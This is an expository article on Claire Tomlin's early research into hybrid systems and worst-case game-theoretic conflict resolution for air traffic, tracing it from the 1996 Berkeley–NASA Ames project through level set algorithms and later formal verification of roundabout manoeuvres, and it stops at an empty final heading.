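# Claire Tomlin's early work on hybrid systems and air traffic conflict resolution

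## Free flight and the Berkeley project with NASA Ames, 1995–1996

Claire Tomlin (born 1969) is a control engineer at the University of California, Berkeley. She studies hybrid systems, such as an aircraft on autopilot, in which software switches between settings while the machine moves continuously. She began this work in the mid-1990s as a doctoral student of Shankar Sastry at Berkeley, in a project on air traffic with NASA's Ames Research Center and the avionics company Honeywell. The aviation industry was then proposing to let pilots choose their own routes instead of following fixed lanes, which required showing that aircraft would still stay safely apart. Tomlin, Sastry and their colleagues George Pappas, John Lygeros and Datta Godbole treated the other aircraft as an opponent who might make the worst possible move, and calculated the positions from which the aircraft would stay safely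 apart even then.

### Air traffic and the free flight proposal

Airliners over the United States in the 1990s flew along jetways, fixed routes between radio beacons on the ground. Controllers kept them apart by watching radar and talking to pilots over congested voice channels. Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry described problems with this system in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management* (1998). Aircraft could not fly straight to their destinations or take advantage of favourable winds. Near big cities, controllers often coped with the load by keeping aircraft in holding patterns. Most control centres ran on computers nearly 30 years old. Forecasters expected American traffic to grow by 3 to 5 percent a year for at least 15 years, and traffic across the Pacific to grow by nearly 15 percent a year.

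The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the American system, backed an alternative called free flight. Its brochure *Free Flight* promised to combine the flexibility of visual flying, where pilots choose their own paths and watch for other aircraft, with the protection of instrument flying, where controllers separate the traffic. Controllers would impose restrictions only to keep aircraft apart, stay within an airport's capacity, keep traffic out of special-use airspace such as military zones, or protect a flight's safety in other ways. According to RTCA's *Free Flight Action Plan* (1996), the FAA's administrator asked RTCA, an advisory body of industry and government, on 20 April 1995 to form a task force to plan how to implement free flight. The task force finished in October with 44 recommendations.

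The proposal is based on two imaginary cylinders around each aircraft. The inner one, the protected zone, had a radius of 2.5 nautical miles over the United States and a height of 2,000 feet (1,000 feet for aircraft below 29,000 feet). Two aircraft are in conflict, or have lost separation, when their protected zones overlap. At the same altitude, this happens when they come within 5 nautical miles of each other. The outer cylinder is the alert zone. When one aircraft enters another's alert zone, the two exchange positions and intentions and work out whether either needs to maneuver. The size of the alert zone was still under debate in 1998.

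Proposals for free flight differed on how much authority would pass to the cockpit. The GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in *National Airspace System* (1998) that controllers would keep the final decision. The Berkeley group wanted to go further. In *A Next Generation Architecture for Air Traffic Management Systems* (1997), Pappas, Tomlin and colleagues proposed that aircraft resolve conflicts among themselves in the emptier airspace between cities, while controllers managed the overall flow and stepped in when the aircraft failed to resolve a conflict. They argued that a central controller is a single point of failure and needs constant upgrades, whereas every new aircraft comes with its own computer. They also acknowledged that a wholly decentralised system would be inefficient and lead to conflict, and they left the crowded airspace around airports under ground control.

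### What NASA Ames supplied

The five Berkeley researchers and George Meyer of NASA Ames wrote the project's first conference paper, which came out in December 1995. Meyer had ties to both institutions. He had three degrees from Berkeley, had worked at Ames since 1963 and regularly worked with universities through research grants, according to *George W. Meyer*, a profile from the American Automatic Control Council (A2C2). Tomlin was a visiting researcher at Ames from 1994 to 1998 and at Honeywell's technology centre in 1997, according to A2C2's *Claire Tomlin*.

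In *Conflict Resolution for Multi-Agent Hybrid Systems*, Pappas, Tomlin and Sastry (1996) acknowledged one grant from NASA and one from the Army Research Office. A year later, in *Hybrid control models of next generation air traffic management*, Tomlin, Pappas and colleagues (1997) acknowledged a different NASA grant, further Army funding, and funding from NASA's air transportation technology programme, which Berkeley received as a subcontract through Honeywell. NASA also funded other mathematical work on the same problem. In *Final Report NASA Grant #NAG2-1041*, Hermann described two quite different approaches to hybrid systems in air traffic control and reported that both were still preliminary when the grant ended without renewal.

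Ames also had working software, the Center-TRACON Automation System (CTAS), whose main algorithms came from Heinz Erzberger. CTAS took in radar tracks, flight plans and weather, and advised controllers on landing order, descents and spacing. By 1997 it was in field tests at Denver and Dallas–Fort Worth. The Berkeley group's design included CTAS, or a similar tool from the MITRE Corporation, as the ground system for the busy airspace near airports. Some of the problems also came from Ames. Meyer was working on hybrid flight management himself. In *Closed-Loop Hybrid Flight Management Systems* (1997), he considered how an aircraft should recover from atmospheric disturbances that would push its autopilot outside its working range.

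Ames's own researchers approached conflicts between aircraft differently from the Berkeley group. Erzberger and his colleague Russell Paielli estimated the probability of a conflict from the errors in predicted trajectories. The Berkeley group wanted a guarantee for the worst case. Pappas told the science writer Barry Cipra, "we're not fans of the average-safe approach." Cipra described both efforts in *Keeping the Wild Blue Yonder Under Control* in 2000, when Ames's tools were already in daily use at Dallas–Fort Worth. The Berkeley papers of 1996 to 1998 report proofs, calculations and simulations, but no trial inside CTAS. On this record, Ames was more a sponsor, host and source of research problems for the project than a user of its results.

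### The vocabulary of the problem

A hybrid system switches between discrete modes, each with its own continuous motion described by differential equations. For an airliner, the modes might be "cruise", "turn left" and "climb". Tomlin told Cipra that this is a simplification, but that it matches how pilots already fly, by giving the autopilot one instruction after another.

Suppose two airliners are flying at the same level on the same heading, one 8 nautical miles behind the other, and consider the problem from the rear aircraft. Its own speed is the control, the input that the designer chooses; say it can be anything from 420 to 480 knots. The speed of the aircraft in front is the disturbance, an input that the designer cannot choose but can bound, say between 400 and 500 knots. The target set contains every arrangement that already counts as a failure, here any in which the two are less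 than 5 miles apart. (The word comes from pursuit games, where the pursuer is trying to reach the target. The aircraft is trying to stay out of it.)

If the leader slows to 400 knots, the follower can slow only to 420. The gap then closes at 20 knots, and the 3 spare miles are gone in nine minutes. The starting arrangement therefore belongs to the unsafe set, which contains the states from which the disturbance can force the system into the target set whatever the control does. All other states make up the safe set. If the follower could also slow to 400 knots, every gap of 5 miles or more would be safe. Adding a mode such as "turn left" also shrinks the unsafe set, because the follower can then leave the line.

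Verification means proving that a given design never enters the target set, while synthesis means deriving a design that is safe by construction. Synthesis takes little extra work once the unsafe set is known. A least restrictive control lets the pilot do anything inside the safe set, such as save fuel, and imposes a particular action only at the set's boundary. The guarantee holds only within the assumed bounds, so it would not cover a leader that slowed to 380 knots.

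### Pursuit games, automata and automated highways

Taken separately, very few of these ideas were new in 1995. Rufus Isaacs had founded the theory of pursuit games, in which one player tries to catch another and differential equations describe how both move. The main task is to find the surface that separates starting positions that lead to capture from those that lead to escape. In 1972 A. W. Merz worked through the game of two identical cars, which have the same speed and minimum turning radius. Two aircraft at the same altitude pose nearly the same problem, although the group's papers of 1996 and 1998 cite Isaacs's tradition and not Merz.

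Computer scientists had reached a similar idea while working on a different problem. The logician Alonzo Church asked how to build a machine that meets its specification whatever inputs arrive, and J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber were among those who solved this for machines with finitely many states. For a safety requirement, the method starts from the bad states, adds every state from which the opponent can force a move into them, and repeats until there are no more to add; the remaining states are safe. In the 1990s Oded Maler, Amir Pnueli, Joseph Sifakis and others extended such games to automata with clocks. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry named both lines of work as precursors in their 2000 paper *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*. Neither line had dealt with a machine that both switches modes and moves like an aircraft, and the automata games allowed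 only very simple continuous motion.

The nearest precursor was work at Berkeley by Lygeros, Godbole and Sastry, who had been designing controllers for automated highways, where cars would travel in platoons a metre or two apart. In *A Design Framework for Hierarchical, Hybrid Control* (1997), they treated the neighbouring cars' actions as a disturbance and the design as a game between control and disturbance. The designer looks for the best control and the worst disturbance. If the requirements hold for that pair, the design works. If they fail, no controller can succeed against that disturbance, and the only remedy is to limit it, which for other vehicles means getting them to communicate and coordinate. This reasoning applied to aircraft almost unchanged, but the case for platoons also assumed that cars could survive collisions at low relative speed, and that assumption did not carry over.

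### The 1996 architecture

Pappas, Tomlin and Sastry presented their scheme in Kobe in December 1996. They defined three zones around each aircraft: a detection zone of about 100 miles, set by the range of its sensors, an alert zone of about 30 miles and a protected zone of about 2.5 miles. Between 100 and 30 miles, an aircraft would try to resolve a conflict alone by making small changes of speed. Inside 30 miles, it would turn or change altitude according to a manoeuvre agreed in advance. If that failed too, the air traffic controller would intervene. This order was meant to keep every aircraft on its preferred route for as long as possible.

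A change in speed has more effect over a longer distance. An aircraft that slows from 480 to 455 knots falls about 5 nautical miles behind schedule in the time it would have taken to fly 100 miles, but only about 1.5 miles behind in the time it would have taken to fly 30.

The game applies to the distant conflicts. Pappas and colleagues considered two aircraft flying straight at the same altitude, each free to vary its speed between fixed limits. The game is zero-sum, with one aircraft, the evader, trying to maximize the distance between them and the other, the pursuer, trying to minimize it. In the solution, each aircraft flies at one of its speed limits. The evader flies as slowly as it can if the pursuer is ahead and as fast as it can if the pursuer is behind. The pursuer flies at top speed when heading towards the evader and at its lowest speed when heading away. These conditions combine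 into four cases, and the solution switches between them, so even this simple problem becomes a hybrid system.

The group then wrote a program to calculate the unsafe set for several angles between the two headings. An aircraft outside the set can avoid a conflict without the other's help. An aircraft inside it loses the game in the worst case, so the two have to coordinate. However, the examples let both speeds vary by a factor of five, which is impossible for an airliner at cruising altitude. They therefore illustrate the method but do not show that small speed changes would usually be enough. A year later the group also justified the uncooperative game differently, as the safest course for an aircraft that cannot communicate with the other at all.

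Close conflicts begin with a prediction. Each aircraft transmits its speed and heading, and as long as both fly straight the squared distance between them is a quadratic in time, *a*₂*t*² + *a*₁*t* + *a*₀, where *a*₂ is the square of their relative speed and *a*₀ the square of their present distance. The closest approach comes at *t* = −*a*₁/(2*a*₂), unless that time has already passed. If the predicted distance is too small, the aircraft choose one of three manoeuvres:

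- **Overtake.** The faster aircraft flies two sides of a triangle that just touches a 5-mile circle around the slower one. The quickest such detour approaches a 45-degree turn as the speed advantage grows, and takes the aircraft about 7 miles off its line.
- **Head-on.** Neither aircraft has a better claim to hold its course, so both turn away by 45 degrees and move 5 miles aside.
- **Roundabout.** Three aircraft fly around a common circle at a set speed, without overtaking. A newcomer waits until the others are outside its protected zone, if necessary in a holding pattern.

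Afterwards the aircraft speed up to regain their schedules.

The safety claims are not all equally well supported. The solution of the speed game, the formula for the closest approach and the 45-degree limit are formal propositions, proved in a longer Berkeley memorandum. The overtake is safe by construction, because the path never enters the zone. The head-on manoeuvre relies for its safety on a generous 5 miles, which the paper concedes is not optimal. The paper describes the difficulty of proving that anything tighter would be safe across a range of speeds, and leaves that to a verification tool such as HyTech, which automates proofs that a system will or will not reach certain states from given starting conditions and within given limits. It reports that HyTech was used to check the manoeuvres, citing a separate note by Tomlin, but does not give the speed limits or starting positions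 for which the roundabout passed.

The list of three manoeuvres had not been proved complete either. In *Generation of Conflict Resolution Maneuvers for Air Traffic Management*, Kosecka, Tomlin and colleagues (1997) tried to extend it with a technique from robotics. In their simulations, each aircraft was pulled towards its destination, pushed away from the others, and steered around them in an agreed direction. With several equal aircraft, a roundabout emerged by itself. Some of the other paths required turns that no aircraft could fly or brought aircraft too close together, so the group used the paths only as rough guides and redrew them in straight segments to be verified.

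The segments were straight partly because of the tools' limits. HyTech works on automata whose continuous variables change at rates within simple linear bounds, which suits an aircraft holding its heading at an uncertain speed. It does not suit a turning aircraft, whose direction of motion changes continuously. The speed game also left out turning, and in 1996 Pappas and colleagues listed turning first among topics for further research.

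## The 1998 paper: two aircraft as a game against the worst case

Tomlin and colleagues added turning to the game in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, published in the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in April 1998. Airliners already carried a last-minute warning system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which advised pilots to climb or descend, but its advice had no formal proof of safety. The paper gives a way to prove a manoeuvre safe in advance, by calculating the starting positions from which an aircraft will stay at least 5 miles from another, whatever the other does within known limits.

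### Relative motion and the target set

A conflict depends only on where one aircraft is relative to the other, so the paper places aircraft 1 at the origin, pointing along the *x* axis. Three numbers then describe the encounter: *x* is how far aircraft 2 is ahead, *y* is how far it is to the left, and *φ* is the angle between the two headings. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds and *ω*₁ and *ω*₂ the turn rates (positive to the left), the equations of motion are:

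d*x*/d*t* = −*v*₁ + *v*₂ cos *φ* + *ω*₁*y*

d*y*/d*t* = *v*₂ sin *φ* − *ω*₁*x*

d*φ*/d*t* = *ω*₂ − *ω*₁

Aircraft 1's speed closes the gap ahead, and any part of aircraft 2's velocity in the same direction widens it. The equations include terms in *ω*₁ because the axes turn with aircraft 1, so when it turns left, everything around it appears to swing right.

The target set contains all states with *x*² + *y*² ≤ 5². It is a cylinder with a radius of 5 miles, whose height is the range of possible headings, not altitude. The control *u* is aircraft 1's speed or turn rate, and the disturbance *d* is aircraft 2's.

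### The value of the game

The game runs from a negative time *t* up to time 0. Its score is the final value of *l* = *x*² + *y*² − 25, where *x*² + *y*² is the squared distance between the aircraft. The score is negative if they end in conflict. Aircraft 1 tries to maximize the score and aircraft 2 tries to minimize it. The value *J*\* is the score when both play their best. The method assumes that this value is the same whichever player's choice comes first in the calculation, a condition called a saddle solution.

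At time 0 the value is simply *l*. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation extends it to earlier times:

−∂*J*\*/∂*t* = *H*\*(*x*, ∂*J*\*/∂*x*), where *H*\*(*x*, *p*) = max over *u* of min over *d* of *p* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)

Here *x* stands for all three coordinates, and *f* is the right-hand side of the equations of motion. The vector *p* is the gradient of the value, so *p* · *f* is the rate at which the value changes as the aircraft move. *H*\* is that rate when both sides play optimally.

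This equation is a flawed test of safety because it counts only the final distance. Suppose two aircraft fly head-on from 32 miles apart, each at 8 miles a minute. They meet after two minutes, but after four they are 32 miles apart again, so the encounter would count as safe in a four-minute game. Tomlin and colleagues therefore replaced the right-hand side with min{0, *H*\*}. The left-hand side is the rate at which the value changes as the game gets longer. This change means it can never be positive, so a state that is unsafe in a short game stays unsafe in every longer one.

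The unsafe set consists of the states whose value is negative for a game of unlimited length. Tomlin and colleagues suggested that 20 minutes would be long enough in practice, since only aircraft inside the alert zone matter.

The solution also provides the least restrictive control, which imposes the optimal control *u*\* only at the boundary of the unsafe set. An aircraft that always used *u*\* would be just as safe, but it would spend the whole flight at its minimum or maximum speed or in its tightest turn, and couldn't adjust its flight to save fuel or give passengers a smooth ride.

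### Two cases: turning and changing speed

In the first case, both speeds are fixed and each aircraft controls its turn rate, with limits scaled to −1 and 1. At the edge of the target set, a turn changes an aircraft's direction but does not immediately change the distance, so the distance alone does not show which way to turn. Tomlin and colleagues started from the states in which the aircraft just graze the 5-mile limit, neither closing nor separating, and worked out the best turns an instant earlier. Both aircraft turn at their full rates, aircraft 1 away from aircraft 2 and aircraft 2 towards aircraft 1. Following these paths backwards in time traces the boundary of the unsafe set.

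They derived the boundary only up to the first switch, where one aircraft's best turn reverses direction. The boundary has a kink there and the value is no longer smooth, but this form of the equation requires a smooth value. For some limits on the turn rates, pieces of the boundary also cross. It is unclear whether *u*\* is the only safe control at the crossing.

The second case is the speed game of 1996, with the same rule. Aircraft 1 slows down if aircraft 2 is ahead and speeds up if it is behind, while aircraft 2 flies at top speed when heading towards aircraft 1 and at its lowest speed when heading away. The paper's appendix proves that neither aircraft can gain by departing from its part of the rule, but only as long as aircraft 2 does not switch between ahead and behind, or between heading towards and heading away. If it does, the time must be split at the switch and each part solved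 separately.

An example in the paper's scaled units shows why this condition matters. Aircraft 1 can fly at any speed from 2 to 4, and aircraft 2 at any speed from 1 to 5. Aircraft 2 starts at (10, −2), which is 10 ahead of aircraft 1 and 2 to its right, and crosses from right to left at 90 degrees. If both fly at 3, they pass 5.7 apart.

Now suppose that aircraft 2 flies at a speed of 1. The forward gap of 10 shrinks by 2 to 4 per unit of time, so it reaches zero after 2.5 to 5 units, however aircraft 1 varies its speed. By then aircraft 2 has moved from 2 to the right of aircraft 1 to between 0.5 and 3 to its left. The two aircraft are side by side and less than 5 apart, so the starting position belongs to the unsafe set.

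Applying the switching rule only at the start would not have revealed this. Aircraft 2 is then heading towards aircraft 1, so the rule gives it a speed of 5. If it held that speed, it would pass at least 6.5 away from aircraft 1, whatever steady speed aircraft 1 flew. After 0.4 units, aircraft 2 crosses the line ahead of aircraft 1, the sign changes, and the rule's speed drops to 1. With aircraft 1 flying at 2, the two then pass 4.1 apart. This is still not the worst that aircraft 2 can do, since they would pass 2.7 apart if it flew at 1 throughout.

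### A manoeuvre with four modes

Tomlin and colleagues then applied the method to a manoeuvre with four modes: cruise, left, straight and right. The aircraft cruise until they are a certain distance apart, then both turn 45 degrees. When each has moved far enough sideways, they return to their original headings and fly straight past each other. They then turn the opposite way to rejoin their routes. The example uses the same speeds and 90-degree crossing as above, with an alert zone of 25 miles.

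Aircraft 2 cooperates in this manoeuvre by turning at the same instant and by the same angle as aircraft 1, but its speed remains uncertain and the calculation assumes the worst case. In aircraft 1's frame of reference, the joint turn rotates aircraft 2's position around the origin, which can make an unsafe position safe. In the illustration above, if both aircraft turn right by 45 degrees at the start, aircraft 2 is then 8.5 ahead and 5.7 to the left, and moving further left. While they hold those headings, they cannot come closer than 5.7 at any speed.

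To find the unsafe set for the whole manoeuvre, Tomlin and colleagues adapted the computer scientists' method for finite machines, working backwards from the target set. Each round adds the states from which a change of mode leads into the set, as in the original method. It also adds the states from which the disturbance can force the system into the set within a mode, which are found using the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. The calculation has reached a fixed point when a round adds no new states.

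They first left the distances for changing mode unspecified and overlaid the unsafe sets of the four modes. Positions that are unsafe in every mode form the smallest possible unsafe set, since from anywhere else the aircraft can switch to a safe mode in time. When they placed the switches on the boundary of that set, the calculation reached a fixed point after three iterations. The resulting diagram of the alert zone shows which positions become safe with a turn to one side, the other, or either, and which remain unsafe.

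### The limits of the guarantee

The result covers two aircraft in level flight whose possible speeds are known, and assumes that both change heading instantly and at the same time. An airliner flying at 480 knots and turning by one degree per second needs 45 seconds to turn by 45 degrees. It covers 6 nautical miles in that time, which is more than the separation the manoeuvre is meant to protect. The speed and turning cases were also simple enough to work out largely by hand. The paper had no general numerical method for solving the equation, and named this as the next problem.

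In their European survey, *Inventory of Decentralized Conflict Detection and Resolution Systems in Air Traffic* (2003), Dimarogonas and Kyriakopoulos noted that the repeated calculation is not certain to converge in general. They regarded the method as a way of planning flights in which conflict is impossible, not of resolving conflicts as they arise, and thought it "highly unlikely" to give useful results for more than two aircraft. The 1998 paper had been more ambitious, proposing that such algorithms run in the cockpit or at ground control. John Lygeros, who had worked on the Berkeley project, was one of the survey's internal reviewers.

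### Later checks of the roundabout

The paper also showed a roundabout for three aircraft as a manoeuvre the technique might verify, but did not include the game calculation for it. Other researchers took up the problem. In *Modeling free flight with collision avoidance* (2001), Massink built a model, searched its reachable states to find the aircraft's best trajectories, and compared these with published solutions. According to a later review by André Platzer and Edmund Clarke, Massink and a co-author used discrete approximations of the motion, and Damm and colleagues showed that a discrete version of the roundabout is safe for aircraft whose paths cross at right angles.

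The right angle was essential. In *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* (2007), Platzer and Clarke tested a version in which two aircraft turn by a fixed angle, fly a half circle and turn back. For a reasonable range of settings, their program always found starting paths from which the aircraft came within about 0.0016 miles (roughly 3 metres) of each other. This shows that a roundabout that works in one arrangement may be unsafe in others. It does not refute the 1998 result, which concerned a different manoeuvre with straight segments. Platzer and Clarke proposed choosing each aircraft's turning angle from its position, so that it joins the circle along a tangent.

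The joining turn was still instantaneous. Two years later, in *Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (2009), Platzer and Clarke replaced it with a curve that an aircraft could fly. Each aircraft heads for the agreed centre of a circle of radius *r*. When it is √3 *r* from the centre, it curves right through 60 degrees to join the circle along a tangent. It then follows the circle to the left until it can leave in its original direction.

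The proof divides the manoeuvre into phases and shows that each ends in a state from which the next is safe. The aircraft must agree on the roundabout while they are at least √2(*p* + 2π*r*/3) apart, where *p* is the required separation and *r* is the radius of the circle. If both are 5 miles, this distance is about 22 miles.

Their software, KeYmaera, constructed most of the proof automatically. It also proved the simpler version, with instantaneous entry, for up to five aircraft. The calculation took 10 seconds for two aircraft and 31 minutes for five.

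These proofs handle curved flight exactly and place no limit on how long the aircraft fly, but they no longer treat the other aircraft as a hostile opponent, as the 1998 paper did. Once the aircraft agree on a roundabout, both follow it at the same speed and change phase together. Platzer and Clarke left different speeds, disturbances and newly arriving aircraft to future work. Later proofs removed some of these restrictions. The web page *Case Study*, an overview of this work from Platzer's group, describes controllers that keep any number of aircraft apart, even when another aircraft approaches without knowing that a manoeuvre is under way.

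### Worst cases and probabilities

The researchers at NASA Ames disagreed with the Berkeley group about what a conflict system should guarantee. In *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, Paielli and Erzberger (1996) argued that the probability of a conflict cannot be cut to zero without "gross inefficiency". They also thought this unnecessary, because human controllers would catch the remaining conflicts. In their view the difficult decision was when to act, because an earlier manoeuvre is gentler and adds less distance to the flight but is more likely to prove unnecessary.

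Paielli and Erzberger treated errors in predicted positions as normally distributed. An airliner's typical sideways error stays at about 1 nautical mile because the autopilot corrects it. Its error along the route grows by about a quarter of a mile per minute, mainly because the wind differs from the forecast. They combined the errors of both aircraft into one and rescaled the coordinates so that the combined error had the same spread in every direction. The probability of a conflict is then the difference between two values of the standard normal distribution. The formula agreed with simulations to within 1.8 percentage points and took less than a thousandth of a second per pair of aircraft.

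With their typical figures, two aircraft on perpendicular paths that are predicted to collide in 20 minutes have about a 67 percent chance of coming within 5 miles of each other. If they are instead predicted to pass 10 miles apart, the chance is still about 16 percent. Diverting every such pair would mean many unnecessary manoeuvres.

The worst-case method needs no probabilities, but its answer depends heavily on the chosen bounds. In the earlier illustration, the starting position was unsafe because aircraft 2 could slow to a third of its expected speed. If both aircraft had to keep their speeds between 2.8 and 3.2, they would always stay at least 5.1 apart, and the same position would be safe. Speeds that follow a normal distribution will occasionally exceed any bound narrow enough to be useful, because the distribution has no upper limit.

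The worst-case method is most justified when the uncertainty is about what another pilot will decide. Paielli and Erzberger assumed that both aircraft would hold a constant velocity during the encounter, and acknowledged that their formula would be inaccurate if one had a large turn or change of speed scheduled nearby. Wind errors can be measured over thousands of flights, but there is no comparable record of how pilots choosing their own routes would behave. Tomlin and colleagues treated the worst-case and probabilistic approaches as compatible, and were already investigating how to calculate the probability of entering the unsafe set.

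ACAS X, which the FAA developed to succeed TCAS, brought the two approaches together. Its designers modelled encounters as a process with random outcomes and calculated a table of scores, which the system uses to choose the advice with the best expected result. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, studied that advice as a game against an aircraft that might make the worst possible move. They proved that a pilot whose advice meets certain conditions can always avoid a near collision, which they defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assumed that the other aircraft manoeuvres within limits and that the pilot's own aircraft is more manoeuvrable.

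The table is too large to verify directly, with at least half a trillion cases to consider, so the theorem does not show that ACAS X always gives advice meeting those conditions. An earlier study described in *Case Study* compared a similar theorem, for an aircraft that flies straight, with the version of ACAS X then under development. It found cases where the system's advice conflicted with the theorem.

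## From a hand calculation to a general algorithm, 1998–2005

Tomlin and her colleagues did their 1998 conflict calculations largely by hand. Over the next seven years, they turned the method into an algorithm for hybrid systems in general, and then into software. Tomlin's doctoral dissertation, *Hybrid Control of Air Traffic Management Systems* (1998), contained the algorithm and the proof of its central step. Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry developed the approach in *Controllers for Reachability Specifications for Hybrid Systems*, published in *Automatica* in 1999. In their 2000 game theory paper, they surveyed the method and applied it to aircraft conflicts, an autopilot and automated highways.

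### The algorithm

The algorithm begins with every state outside the target set and removes states in rounds. Call the states that remain at the start of a round *W*. The round uses two sets:

- **The escape set, Pre₁(*W*).** From these states the control can switch modes and be certain of landing in *W*, whatever the disturbance does.
- **The danger set, Pre₂(*W*ᶜ).** This contains everything outside *W*, plus the states in *W* from which the disturbance may be able to cause a switch out of *W*, whatever the control does.

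The round removes every state from which the disturbance can drive the system into the danger set before it touches the escape set. Tomlin and colleagues wrote this in 2000 as

*W*(next) = *W* \ Reach(Pre₂(*W*ᶜ), Pre₁(*W*)),

where the backslash means "without". Finding Reach takes a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs calculation within each mode. If a round removes nothing, the algorithm stops, and *W* is the largest set in which the control can keep the system.

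In the earlier example of two airliners flying one behind the other, suppose the gap between them is the only continuous state. In cruise, the gap can close at 20 knots, or a mile every three minutes, so if cruise is the only mode, every gap is eventually unsafe. In a second mode, "weave", the follower makes S-turns that hold its forward progress to 400 knots, the leader's lowest speed, so the gap cannot shrink. Starting to weave takes time, which the model treats as an immediate loss of 1 mile.

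At the start, *W* contains all gaps of 5 miles or more in both modes. An aircraft cruising with a gap of at least 6 miles can start to weave and still have 5, so those states form the escape set. An aircraft cruising with a gap between 5 and 6 miles cannot escape, because a slow leader will close the gap and starting to weave would immediately bring it below 5 miles. The first round removes these states. The second removes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The follower can fly freely until the gap falls to 6 miles, when it must be ready to weave.

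### When the algorithm fails

The rounds go on forever if the example is changed slightly so that an air traffic controller may cancel the weave at any moment, and that order is treated as part of the disturbance. The second round then removes weaving aircraft with gaps under 6 miles, because the controller could send them back to the cruising states that the first round removed. The third round removes cruising aircraft with gaps under 7 miles, because starting to weave would leave them with less than 6. The fourth removes weaving aircraft with gaps under 7 miles, and so on. Every gap is unsafe in this version, but the algorithm never reaches that answer because it extends the unsafe range only a mile at a time.

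Tomlin and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm cannot generally be expected to find the safe set in a finite number of steps. It is certain to finish for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks, and for few richer systems. They thought this limitation mattered less in practice, because engineers usually want a guarantee for a limited time.

On their autopilot example, the algorithm failed in a different way, stopping at once with the wrong answer. The example modelled a DC-8 at cruising speed with five autopilot modes and limits on its speed, climb angle and altitude. Calculations within the modes showed that some permitted states were unsafe. For example, an aircraft climbing steeply near its minimum speed will drop below that speed even at full thrust with its nose lowered. The hybrid algorithm nevertheless classified every permitted state as safe. In the model,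 the autopilot could switch modes infinitely often in zero time, so time did not advance and the aircraft never left its limits. Control theorists call this Zeno behaviour. The suggested remedy was to make the autopilot stay in each mode for some minimum time.

The algorithm worked as intended on a manoeuvre with three modes. Two aircraft cruise, then each turns 90 degrees to its right and flies a half circle, and both return to their original headings. For aircraft with headings 120 degrees apart, the calculation reached a fixed point after three rounds. It showed where it was too early to start the manoeuvre, where the aircraft could start it at will, and where they had to start it immediately. From some positions, the manoeuvre could not prevent a conflict. A wide enough turn eliminated these positions if the aircraft detected each other early enough.

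### Level set methods

The hand calculation of 1998 stopped wherever the value of the game developed a kink. Two existing mathematical ideas made it possible to continue. In the early 1980s, Michael Crandall, Pierre-Louis Lions and Lawrence Evans defined a viscosity solution for the kind of equation that the value satisfies. Roughly, one adds a small term that smooths the value, solves the equation, and then lets the term shrink to zero. Stanley Osher and James Sethian's level set methods, published in 1988, calculate that solution on a grid.

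A level set program stores a number at each grid point, negative inside the unsafe set and positive outside. The boundary lies where the number would be zero. The program starts with the signed distance to the edge of the target set and steps backwards in time. At each grid point it estimates the gradient from neighbouring values, finds the best control and the worst disturbance for that gradient, and updates the number accordingly. It takes the gradient from the side towards which the system is heading, because whether a state is safe depends on where the system goes next.

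For the two airliners in cruise, the starting number is the gap in miles minus 5, so it is 3 at a gap of 8 miles. The leader could close the gap by a mile in three minutes, so going back three minutes lowers the number at 8 miles to 2 and moves the zero from 5 miles to 6. Going back nine minutes moves the zero to 8 miles. In two or three dimensions, the program updates the number at every grid point in the same way, so the boundary can develop corners or change shape without anyone having to trace it.

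In *Level Set Methods for Computation in Hybrid Systems* (2000), Ian Mitchell and Tomlin reported that computing the three-mode manoeuvre took about 75 minutes on a workstation, using a grid of about 90,000 points. The 1998 game in which both aircraft turn needed a three-dimensional grid of about 400,000 points and took 80 minutes. The researchers still had to work out the switches between modes by hand and write them into the code.

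### Correcting the equation

It took several attempts to find an equation that was both correct and suited to a computer. The hard part was counting an aircraft as having failed even if it entered the target set and then left. The 1998 paper had replaced *H*\* with min{0, *H*\*}, while the 2000 paper with Lygeros and Sastry did so only where the value was already zero or negative. The equation therefore changed abruptly at the boundary that the program was tracking. Mitchell and Tomlin found that this caused serious numerical instability. An earlier program could follow the unsafe set for only a few dozen time steps.

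Their program instead solved the original equation, which considers only where the aircraft are at the end of the game, and then kept the lowest value found for any length of game. This worked well numerically, and their paper offered a proof that it gave the same unsafe set, but the proof did not hold in general. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, reported that the approach was unsound for some problems that lack a mathematical property called convexity. They wrote that two of their own earlier papers, the 1999 *Automatica* paper and the 2000 paper with Lygeros and Sastry, had used the version poorly suited to computers. Two others, Mitchell and Tomlin's 2000 paper and a 2001 follow-up with Alexandre Bayen, *Validating a Hamilton–Jacobi Approximation to Hybrid System Reachable Sets*, had used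 the unsound one.

A simple case shows how such a method can miss a danger. Suppose an aircraft is 40 miles from a band of closed airspace 10 miles wide, and is flying straight towards it at a speed of its choice between 4 and 8 miles a minute. It will cross the band whatever speed it chooses, but there is no single moment when it is certain to be inside. At 8 miles a minute it leaves the band after 6.25 minutes, and at 4 miles a minute it does not enter until 10. A calculation that checks one final moment at a time would wrongly classify the aircraft as safe, because for each moment there is a speed that puts it outside the band.

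The 2005 paper solved this by giving the disturbance an extra input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the speed of all motion. At 1 the system moves normally, and at 0 it freezes. The disturbance can now freeze the aircraft as soon as it enters the band, so the aircraft is still inside when the game ends. Slowing or freezing the aircraft doesn't mark any safe state as unsafe, because the aircraft passes only through states it would have reached anyway. When the disturbance chooses this input optimally, *H*\* becomes min{0, *H*\*} everywhere, as in the 1998 paper. Mitchell and colleagues proved that the viscosity solution of this equation describes the unsafe set exactly, even where the value has kinks.

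The theorem covers motion within one mode, but the algorithm for hybrid systems also has to track the states from which the control can escape by switching. Tracking them requires additional constraints, which Mitchell and colleagues were still working on in 2005.

### Why the disturbance moves second

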